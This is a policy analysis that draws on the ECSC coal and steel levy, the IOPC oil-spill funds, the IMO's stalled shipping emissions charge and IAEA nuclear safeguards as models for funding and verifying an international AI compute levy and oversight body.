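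Inspectors needed records to compare with the declared tonnage. The European Commission's *Commission Decision No 2795/80/ECSC of 31 October 1980* (1980) required steel companies to keep the record of each cast, daily production figures, staff logs, stock records, and invoices for raw materials, electricity, gas, fuel oil and oxygen. Companies had to be able to present these for the current year and the previous six. A shorter list from 1974 had not allowed effective checks. The invoices were probably especially useful, because a company that declared only half its output would also have had to explain why its furnaces used so much power.

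Companies sometimes got little warning of an inspection. In July 1977, the European Commission (1977) ordered an inspection at the German steelmaker Röchling-Burbach for 18 August and told its officials to hand over the order immediately before they began. An appeal would not have delayed the inspection. The High Authority also hired private auditors, a practice the European Court of Justice accepted in 1966. A company could not object to how the High Authority had chosen the auditors, but it could produce evidence that their results were wrong.

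In return, the High Authority had to keep companies' trade secrets confidential, particularly their production costs and commercial relations. A company could sue for damages if the High Authority leaked its secrets. That remedy would be weaker in AI, because damages might compensate a company for a leaked price list, but it could not use them to recover a stolen model from everyone who had copied it.

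A company that evaded these duties or knowingly gave false information risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover from coal and steel. The High Authority could add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the violation continued. For the steelworks in the example, if every month were like January, the maximum fine would be about 3 million ECU and the maximum daily penalty about 42,000 ECU. Hiding half its output would save it about 424,000 ECU a year, so the maximum fine alone would outweigh the saving if the chance of detection were above about one in seven. An AI developer that had trained a large model but not yet sold anything would have no turnover, so its fine under the same formula would be zero.

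Some of the best-documented disputes over information arose from a separate ECSC scheme, which charged companies for the scrap metal they bought and used the money to make imported scrap cheaper. In one case before the European Court of Justice, the High Authority claimed that Swiss auditors had found 3,338 tonnes of undeclared scrap by checking an Italian steelmaker's record of materials used. The company's successor disputed this. In the San Michele cases, a group of companies refused to hand over their electricity invoices. The same court ruled against them on 14 December 1962, and four days later the High Authority imposed fines and daily penalties, which the companies also challenged.

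### Appeals and collection

Before imposing a penalty, the High Authority had to hear the company. The company could then appeal to the Court of Justice, which could reconsider the penalty in full and reduce it. A company had one month to appeal other decisions, and only on legal grounds such as abuse of power or a serious procedural error. In these appeals, the judges could not normally replace the High Authority's view of the economic facts with their own.

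A company that appealed still had to pay unless the Court suspended the obligation. The summary of the European Court of Justice's *Acciaieria E Tubificio di Brescia v. The High Authority* (1960) indicates that a company asking for a suspension had to prove that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable damage.

The High Authority had no bailiffs, so if the company still refused to pay, it relied on the member states. A minister in the company's country confirmed that the decision was authentic, and the authorities there then enforced it like a domestic debt. They could not reconsider whether the company owed the money, and only the Court of Justice could halt collection.

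### Twelve years to collect from one company

Macchiorlati Dalmas, a company in Turin, became liable for the levy in January 1953. Karl Roemer, an advocate general (an official who advises the Court on how to decide a case), wrote in *Opinion of Mr Roemer* (1963) that it declared no production for the first few years. In 1955 the company began to send figures, but they did not cover the whole period and it still paid nothing.

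The High Authority sent inspectors and, in 1956, four letters demanding payment. It did not issue an enforceable decision until February 1959, when it ordered the company to pay about 16.1 million lire in levy and 5.4 million lire in surcharges. The company sued, then withdrew its case in 1960 after agreeing to pay in instalments. It eventually paid 20.6 million lire of overdue levy, about $33,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

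That left the surcharges, which the High Authority had reduced from 9.3 million lire to 7 million. The company claimed that officials had promised to cancel them. In December 1963, the Court annulled the demand because the High Authority had not given adequate reasons for it. The High Authority invited the company to comment again and issued a better-reasoned decision in April 1964.

Roemer (1965), in *Opinion of Mr Roemer*, advised the European Court of Justice to uphold this decision but reduce the amount. He thought the High Authority was partly to blame because its inspectors had known the company's output, yet it waited six years to act. In *Macchiorlati Dalmas & Figli v High Authority* (1965), the Court disagreed about the reduction, holding that 12% a year was well within the treaty's maximum of 20% and that the company had shown no special hardship. It also found no evidence of a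 promise.

The High Authority won, but it took twelve years to settle a debt that was small by government standards. The delay did little harm because the steel was not dangerous and the debt was accruing interest. If a training run lasts 100 days, a decision six years later could only help collect money. The High Authority eventually limited old claims to three years in general, and to six where a company had failed to declare its production or had declared it incorrectly.

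### What the levy paid for

The levy paid for administration, research and help for workers who lost their jobs. It also backed the High Authority's loans. The High Authority could borrow only to lend to others, and if a coal or steel company failed to repay, the High Authority could use its reserve and then the levy to pay its own creditors.

Britain joined the ECSC in 1973. British companies paid about £6 million in levies that year, on top of a national entrance fee of £24 million spread over three years (Hansard, *Coal and steel levies*). By June 1988, about 108,000 former steelworkers in Britain had registered for aid, and the government had received £158 million from the ECSC towards the cost (Hansard, 1988).

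This arrangement was weak when the industries declined, because more workers needed help just as the companies became less able to pay. *Decision No 2854/72/ECSC of the Commission of 29 December 1972* (1972) let coal companies with large unsold stocks postpone their payments. By 1982, the levy covered only about half of a budget of 268 million ECU. Maufort describes how contributions from member states and the general European budget helped fill the gap, so the ECSC lost some of the financial independence that the levy had given it.

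The Commission cut the levy rate to zero in 1998 because the existing funds could last until the treaty expired. In 2001, the ECSC still had revenue of about €189 million without charging companies anything, according to vLex's *Financing of European Coal and Steel Community*. The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, fifty years after it entered into force, and the remaining assets went into a fund for coal and steel research.

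### The conditions that made it possible

In return for the levy, coal and steel companies in the six neighbouring states could sell in a common market of 155 million consumers without customs duties or quotas. For West Germany, joining also meant that its neighbours accepted the same controls. An AI levy would offer developers no comparable benefit unless participating states made payment a condition of selling in their markets.

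The levy was also hard to avoid. A company cannot move a coal mine, and moving a steelworks is expensive, whereas an AI developer can rent chips in another country. Many outsiders could also see roughly how much coal or steel a company produced, because these heavy goods pass through railways, ports and customers' warehouses, while a training run produces no physical goods to track.

The encyclopedia article *European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC)* reports that steelmakers feared intervention by the High Authority, and that the treaty fixed its powers in unusually detailed rules. The 1% ceiling is one of these rules. Detailed rules usually go out of date, but the treaty allowed limited changes to the High Authority's powers without ratification in every country. After a transition period, such a change required agreement between the High Authority and five-sixths of the Council, approval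 by the Court and a three-quarters majority in the Assembly. That procedure would probably be too slow for updating a compute threshold.

The Court would be the hardest condition to reproduce, because no court has comparable authority over both American and Chinese AI developers. All six states had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and both sides complied with its rulings. After the judges annulled the High Authority's demand in 1963, the High Authority redid the work properly. The Turin company that lost in 1965 could not ask an Italian judge to overrule the Court.

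## Two international levies on shipping

For decades, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) have directly billed companies that receive oil by sea, and used the money to compensate victims of tanker spills. They now have more than a hundred member states, although no court or common market like the ECSC's covers the whole world. States created the Funds through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Since 2025, IMO members have been trying to introduce a second levy, the Net-Zero Framework, which would charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In December 2026 they put off the decision again.

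### Billing companies for oil spills

When a tanker spills oil, its owner or insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. The Funds pay for damage above that limit. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 150 incidents in over 45 years. According to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* (2025), the main fund, the 1992 Fund, had 122 member states in November 2025. A Supplementary Fund with 33 members offers further compensation.

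Each year, member states must report which companies received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude oil or heavy fuel oil by sea in the previous calendar year, and how much each received. IOPC Funds (2025) explains that oil counts, whatever its origin, each time it enters storage after a sea voyage. A cargo unloaded at one port and then shipped to another therefore counts twice. The treaty combines the oil received by companies under common control in the same country, so a firm cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its imports among subsidiaries.

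A company above the threshold pays on all its oil, whereas the illustrative AI levy charges only for compute above a threshold. The jump in what a company owes on crossing the oil threshold matters little, because a company just over 150,000 tonnes would have owed about £3,500 in March 2026.

Each year, an assembly of member states decides how much money the 1992 Fund needs, and the Fund's staff divide that sum by the total tonnage to get a rate. A General Fund covers administration and roughly the first £4 million of each incident. For a more expensive spill, the assembly creates a separate Major Claims Fund and charges companies according to the oil they received in the year before the spill, so they cannot reduce their share by importing less afterwards.

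Suppose that a company received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years. Its invoice for March 2026 would be:

| Purpose | Oil received in | Rate per tonne | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Fund | 2024 | £0.0055355 | £55,355 |
| *Bow Jubail* spill, 2018 | 2017 | £0.0042006 | £42,006 |
| *Princess Empress* spill, 2023 | 2022 | £0.0034586 | £34,586 |
| *Marine Honour* spill, 2024 | 2023 | £0.0104126 | £104,126 |
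| Total | | | £236,073 |

At an assumed $500 a tonne, a year's oil would be worth $5 billion, so the invoice is less than 0.01% of the oil's value. The 1992 Fund invoices the company directly, and the state owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay. The invoices that year totalled £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025).

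This method avoids the main difficulty of a Pigouvian tax on AI training, because nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. The 1992 Fund waits for a spill, divides the cost among oil importers, and returns what it does not need. After the tanker *Erika* sank off France in 1999, the Fund collected £118 million and later gave back £51.2 million. An AI overseer could divide the cost of a hacked bank in the same way among developers that had trained large models the year before. But the method would fail for a disaster that cost more than the developers could pay. It also gives companies little reason to be careful, since an oil importer pays the same rate whether it hires safe tankers or dangerous ones.

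### Missing reports and unpaid bills

The 1992 Fund relies on governments to tell it which companies to bill. At the end of 2025, 30 member states, about a quarter of the total, had not completed their reports, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026). Seven were missing more than five years of reports, including the Dominican Republic (26 years) and Syria (16). Many states on the list are small or export more oil than they import, so the lost revenue is probably modest. But a government that reports nothing can spare its companies the levy, and companies elsewhere then pay more.

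The member states' main sanction is to delay compensation. Under a 2016 resolution, which built on a 2008 policy, the 1992 Fund assesses spill claims from a government that is two reports behind but does not pay them until the reports arrive. The same applies if a company in the country has owed contributions for two years. Fishermen and other private victims are still paid. IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026) lists 15 states subject to this measure at the end of February 2026, including Russia, where contributions were overdue. Thirty-six states, possibly including some of those 15, could not sit on the executive committee or nominate members of the audit body.

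Neither penalty affects a government much unless it has an oil spill or wants a seat. In 2023 the member states adopted a stronger measure, which lets the 1992 Fund's director estimate a country's oil receipts from trusted sources and send bills based on the estimate. Staff made estimates for six countries, invited comments, and sent invoices in March 2025. Panama was one of the six, and by February 2026 it was no longer on the list of states with delayed compensation. If a government refused to name its AI developers, an AI overseer could also send bills estimated from chip sales and electricity use. An inflated estimate would give a developer a reason to produce its records.

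Sanctions can stop companies from paying a levy even if they want to. Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund* reports that the IOPC Funds have waived interest on Iran's overdue contributions since 2023 and still cover its oil spills. An AI levy could run into the same problem if the United States barred banks from handling a Chinese developer's payments.

The Supplementary Fund has also limited how much one country pays. When it first charged a levy, in 2006, companies in Japan had received 31.64% of the oil, but a temporary rule capped any country's share of the bill at 20%. Japanese companies therefore paid about £0.0011 per tonne, while companies elsewhere paid about £0.0020. The rule lapsed in 2010, once the members' combined tonnage had grown enough. American developers would probably owe well over 20% of an AI levy. A cap might make it easier for their government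 to agree, but developers in the country that trains the most large models would then pay the lowest rate.

### How the emissions charge would work

The Net-Zero Framework would apply to ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. These ships emit 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee, 83rd session (MEPC 83), 7-11 April 2025* (2025). The framework would set limits on fuel intensity, the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy, including those from producing the fuel. A ship would pay only for emissions above the limits.

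The version that states approved in 2025 has two limits, both relative to shipping's 2008 average of 93.3 grams of emissions per megajoule. In 2028, the looser limit (the base target) would be 4% below that average, and the stricter one (the direct compliance target) would be 17% below it. Until 2030, a ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. By 2035, the limits would be 30% and 43% below the 2008 average.

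Suppose that a cargo ship burns 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil in 2028. The fuel contains about 400 million megajoules of energy, and at 93.3 grams per megajoule the ship emits 37,320 tonnes. About 1,493 tonnes (4%) are above the looser limit, and 4,852 tonnes (the next 13%) are between the two:

charge = (1,493 × $380) + (4,852 × $100) ≈ $1.05 million

In late November 2026, fuel oil cost an average of $824.50 a tonne at 20 large ports, according to prices published with Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). At that price, the ship's fuel bill would be $8.2 million, and the charge would add about 13%. If the owner changed nothing and the prices stayed the same, the charge would reach $4.7 million in 2035, more than half the fuel bill.

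The owner would pay by buying "remedial units" through an IMO registry, which would hold an account for each ship. A ship that did better than the stricter limit would earn surplus units. Its owner could save them for up to two years or transfer them to another ship, which could use them in place of the $380 units. The money from remedial units would go into an IMO fund to reward ships that use very clean fuels and to help developing countries.

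The IMO has no inspectors on board ships, so it would rely on flag states, the countries where ships are registered. Each year the flag state, or a private company acting for it, would verify the ship's fuel data, send the results to the registry, and issue a certificate once the ship had settled its account. A flag state may be tempted to be lenient, since owners can choose where to register and many countries earn fees from registration. As a second check, officials in port states inspect visiting foreign ships and can detain any without a valid certificate.

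The framework would be part of MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, which forbids parties from treating ships from non-parties more favourably. A shipowner therefore couldn't avoid the charge by registering a ship in a country outside the treaty, unless the ship also stayed away from every port that enforced the charge. Barring an AI model from a market until its developer had paid a levy would work in much the same way.

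### From approval to deadlock

Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that Pacific island states originally wanted a flat levy on shipping emissions and regarded the Net-Zero Framework as a compromise. In April 2025, 63 states voted to approve the draft, 16 voted against it and 24 abstained, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The United States had walked out of the talks.

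After approval, the draft still needed formal adoption at a special session in October 2025, which requires the support of two-thirds of the treaty parties that vote. Before the session, the United States threatened supporting countries with trade and port restrictions, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). *IMO’s MEPC’s Extraordinary Session and the delay of the Net-Zero Framework* (Kühl, 2025) reports that the American delegation repeated the warning of sanctions in the meeting, while Saudi Arabia and other oil producers turned from arguing about substance to procedural tactics.

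The states then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025) write that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote, but WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia. If the 57 had then opposed adoption, supporters would have had 46% of the vote, far short of two-thirds.

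Opponents also tried to change how an approved measure would take effect. MARPOL amendments normally take effect automatically unless objections come from a third of the parties, or from parties that together register half of the world's merchant tonnage. Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO* reports that opponents pushed to require each state's explicit acceptance instead, a procedure that rarely succeeds.

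A year of further talks changed little. At a meeting in spring 2026, 55 countries spoke in support of the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. In November, the United States said it could accept rules starting in 2029 if they included no carbon tax and no fund run by the IMO, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Open to 2029 Start for IMO Emissions Deal* (2026), which relies on informal reports of the meeting.

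The IMO's environment committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and used the day reserved for the adoption vote to continue negotiating. It ended with a three-page outline that Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez said was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US maritime regulator had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states.

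The outline would start with a single limit and split it into two at an unspecified date. It leaves the new targets blank. It would also let shipowners invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that an owner could earn a return for missing its target. Delegates will meet again in April 2027. If they approve a new text then, they could adopt it in October, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. The rules could enter into force in 2029, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The original framework could still formally be adopted, though Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, considers that increasingly unlikely.

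### Why only one levy has survived

The two levies differ most obviously in cost. The oil company in the first example pays about two pence per tonne of oil it receives, while the ship in the second would pay about $105 per tonne of fuel it burns, more than 3,000 times as much. Companies in Germany received 30.6 million tonnes of oil in 2024, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing oil received 2024* (2026), and at the published rate they owed the General Fund about £170,000 in total. Few governments would start a diplomatic fight over so little. The emissions charge has to be much higher because it is meant to make clean fuel worth buying. An AI levy that only paid for inspections would be closer in size to the oil levy, but one meant to deter large training runs would, like the emissions charge, have to be high enough that governments might fight over it.

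The payers also get different things in return. The oil levy pays for damage caused by the industry's own cargo and gives victims an alternative to suing everyone involved. Shipowners contribute too, through their insurers. Comité Maritime International describes an agreement under which the two sides will correct the imbalance if either has borne more than 60% of the total cost. By contrast, a shipowner that paid the emissions charge would help finance competitors with cleaner ships, while the climate benefit would go to everyone, including countries that had refused to take part.

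Schuler reports that 107 shipping organisations nevertheless urged governments to agree on a global framework, because the alternative is a patchwork of regional rules. They worried mainly about the payments. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026), the chief executive of Lloyd's Register, a ship inspection company, noted that nobody has experience of running a worldwide carbon price. The strongest opposition came from the United States, which argued that consumers would end up paying, and from oil-producing states. AI developers' support for a levy might also not be enough if their governments opposed it.

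The United States had no veto over the emissions charge, because it has one vote at the IMO and registers only a small part of the world's merchant fleet. Panama and Liberia have more formal power to block an amendment, because together they register about 30% of the world's tonnage. An observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026) lists both among the opponents. The United States exerted its influence outside the voting rules, by threatening other countries' trade and officials. Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*, call the dispute a test of whether multilateral institutions can defy the United States. If an AI treaty copied the tonnage rule but counted computing power, the United States would probably have a formal veto as well.

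The oil levy never needed the consent of the United States, which stayed out of the 1992 Fund and pays for its own spills partly through a tax on oil. China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The absence of the United States and mainland China does little harm to the members, because the Fund does not have to compensate victims of spills on their coasts. An AI levy would lack this protection, because a dangerous model trained in a non-party could harm people in every member state, and the levy would have collected nothing from its developer.

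The two levies also have different legal foundations. States that joined the 1992 Fund ratified a treaty whose whole purpose was to collect contributions and pay compensation. The IMO is trying to add a charge by amending an existing treaty, and Ship & Bunker reports that several delegations consider mandatory payments outside the scope of the relevant MARPOL annex. An AI body that started with reporting duties alone could face the same objection if it later tried to introduce a levy. Writing the power to charge into the founding treaty would avoid that objection, but fewer states might join.

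Countries can charge ships that use their ports even without a global agreement. The EU has included shipping in its carbon market since 2024, and it can collect without the consent of a ship's flag state because the ship has to enter a European port to deliver cargo there. German shipowners support global rules partly because European requirements put them at a disadvantage, cash.ch reports. Countries with large AI markets would have similar leverage over foreign developers, though some developers might withhold their models from those markets.

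## The International Atomic Energy Agency

Both shipping levies depend on governments to report honestly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, sends inspectors to check what governments report about their nuclear material. It charges nuclear companies nothing, so it is a model for collecting and checking information, not for raising money. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and notes that in 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and two colleagues called for a body like the IAEA.

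### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Agency's best-known task comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. The five members that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, which the more advanced countries promise to share. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. These four and the original five are the only countries with nuclear weapons today.

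The Agency's safeguards cover all nuclear material in the countries that renounced nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty that copied this division would cover countries without leading developers and largely exempt the United States and China. That might slow the spread of dangerous models to new countries, but inspectors would get few training logs from the companies that train the largest models.

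Safeguards also do not cover reactor safety. National regulators license reactors, while the IAEA publishes safety standards and sends advisers on request. Checking that an AI developer had declared all its large training runs would resemble safeguards, whereas judging its risk documentation would be closer to reactor licensing, a power no country has given the IAEA.

### From declaration to annual conclusion

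A country without nuclear weapons that joins the NPT signs a safeguards agreement with the Agency. The country then sends the Agency a list of all its nuclear material and the designs of its facilities. A national office oversees the accounts, and operators record everything that enters or leaves each part of a plant. The country must report these changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened.

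About once a year, the operator counts and measures everything in stock. The resulting inventory gives the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material (Krawec, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, 2026). Inspectors compare the inventory with the operator's records and check it against the material itself by counting containers, weighing some and taking samples. Between visits, cameras record what happens in storage areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

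How often the Agency checks nuclear material depends on how quickly a country could turn it into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the Agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025).

Analysts in Vienna then combine what the country declared, what inspectors found, and what the Agency learned elsewhere, such as from the press or other governments. Krawec thinks the system works because a false statement in one source has to be consistent with the other two to go unnoticed. The Agency uses this analysis to draw a conclusion about each country every year. For 2025, it reached conclusions on 179 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, according to Sada El-Balad's *سلاح نووي خارج السيطرة.. وكالة الطاقة الذرية عاجزة أمام كوريا الشمالية*, an Egyptian news report. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful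 use. For another 95, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

### How much plutonium is missing

At the centre of the accounts is a sum called the material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg, and ends with 128.5 kg. Then 120 + 300 − 290 − 128.5 = 1.5 kg is unaccounted for.

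The Agency compares such figures with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction. The missing 1.5 kg of plutonium is well below 8 kg, and none may have been lost, because scales and chemical tests are never exact and some plutonium sticks to the pipes.

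If the standard error (the typical error) in the balance is 0.5% of the 300 kg received, it is 1.5 kg. Inspectors can catch a loss 95% of the time, with false alarms only 5% of the time, if the loss is at least about 3.3 times the standard error, or 5 kg. They would probably notice if 8 kg disappeared. But in a plant that received 8,000 kg a year and measured it equally well, the standard error would be 40 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect only losses above about 130 kg, or 16 significant quantities. Accounting alone cannot protect a plant of that size, so inspectors there rely heavily on cameras, seals and more frequent measurements.

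Like the significant quantity, a compute threshold would define how much is enough to worry about. The physics of plutonium has not changed since the Agency chose 8 kg, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model.

### Correct and complete declarations

NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes safeguards as a check that a country's declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is correct if the listed material is there in the stated amounts, and complete if the country has left nothing out. The material balance tests only correctness, because a secret plant cannot cause a discrepancy in accounts that never included it.

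Iraq showed how much this matters. It had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre the Agency had visited for years, in buildings its inspectors had no right to enter. The Agency had missed the programme mostly because of the limits governments had placed on its inspectors.

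The Agency's 35-country Board of Governors responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They can also ask for access to other places, and they can wipe surfaces with cloths to collect particles too small to see.

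The Additional Protocol is voluntary. In June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 countries with safeguards agreements in force and 144 with an Additional Protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) calls the protocols indispensable for any assurance that a country has no undeclared material. All 75 countries that received the stronger conclusion for 2025 had an Additional Protocol in force.

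An AI overseer would also face both incorrect and incomplete declarations. If a developer declares 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run of 5 × 10²⁶, the declaration is incorrect, and the developer's chip and electricity records might reveal the discrepancy. If it trains the model in a data centre unknown to the overseer, the declaration is incomplete and there are no records to compare. The overseer would then need the equivalent of an Additional Protocol, with powers to trace chip sales and visit undeclared buildings. The experience in Iraq suggests it would be better to have these powers before the first scandal.

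### Who pays for the inspectors

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €172.4 million (about 39%) is for safeguards. Both figures combine amounts in euros and dollars. Other income, mostly voluntary contributions, brings the Agency's total resources to €759 million.

Member states fund the regular budget through assessed contributions based on the UN scale, which mainly reflects national income. The Agency calculates the safeguards part separately so that poorer "shielded" countries pay less towards inspections, and the others make up the difference. The United States pays the largest share.

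The IAEA's finances show the weaknesses of assessed contributions. In its *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA*, the European Union warned of a "looming liquidity crisis" because more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid. The 2026 budget also makes no allowance for inflation, although the IAEA expects its workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

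A levy on reactor operators could have paid for safeguards. The world's reactors generate roughly 2.7 billion megawatt-hours a year, so about six euro cents per megawatt-hour would cover the whole cost, and income would rise with the number of reactors. But the Agency also promotes nuclear power, and a levy would give it a financial reason to do so. Its statute instead requires the Board to divide the costs among the member states.

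The agency's safeguards cost roughly a quarter as much as the computing for the hypothetical training run of 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the hypothetical levy rate of $100,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, with no exempt amount, three or four such runs would pay for an inspectorate of the same size.

### North Korea and the limits of a referral

Inspectors cannot punish anyone. They report to the Agency's director general, who reports to the Board. If the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can withdraw the Agency's assistance and report the country to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members. Its five permanent members, which are also the five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, can each veto such sanctions.

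North Korea tested the Agency's whole safeguards process. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel on a single occasion. The mixture of atoms in inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the Board reported it to the Security Council.

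The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. The United States then negotiated directly, and in 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested a missile and then a nuclear bomb.

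The Agency had detected a problem within months of its first inspections, but the response failed, and better instruments would have made little difference. The Council had more than 13 years to act between the first referral and the nuclear test, although the freeze probably delayed the bomb for much of that time. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor the shutdown of North Korea's main nuclear site, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. The Agency has had no inspectors there since and cannot draw any conclusion about the country.

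### Iran from 2002 to late 2026

Iran's record contains both kinds of failure. The country had belonged to the NPT since 1970 but kept its enrichment programme secret for well over a decade, until 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed a plant at Natanz that inspectors had missed. The Board found Iran in breach of its agreement in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following year.

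This time the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The Council's resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended the earlier measures only after the Council received a report from the IAEA. The inspectors' work therefore gave Iran something it wanted, and an AI overseer's certificate might do the same if it opened access to chips or markets. But the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits the next year, and the UN sanctions returned in 2025.

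The IAEA told its Board that in 2019 and 2020 inspectors used the access rights in the Additional Protocol to visit three undeclared places in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each. Iran never explained them satisfactorily. The inspections worked, but the Board was slow to respond, finding Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, more than five years after the first of those visits.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, 13 June, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The war ended much of the inspection work that was still possible. The Iranian outlet Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) gives what it says is the text of the Agency's latest report, which describes what followed. The Agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.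 The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution. A second war broke out in February 2026.

Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60%, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The Agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, but nobody outside Iran has checked. For almost a year and a half, the Agency has therefore not met its goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

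On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three countries voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Niger) voted against, and eight abstained. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the Agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, used a Council meeting in October to ask Iran for immediate access.

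His efforts had achieved little by December. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its report of 13 November, the Agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but it did not find that Iran had done so. It suggested that inspectors return gradually. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

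Other governments may conclude that inspections offer no protection from attack, since the bombed enrichment plants were under safeguards. Israel and the United States, however, had little need of the Agency's help to find them. This matters for AI because, according to Hatz, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 that rival powers could deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack AI infrastructure. If states adopted that idea, a register of large data centres would also be a list of targets, and states would have good reason to leave some of their data centres out.

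### Which tools would work for AI

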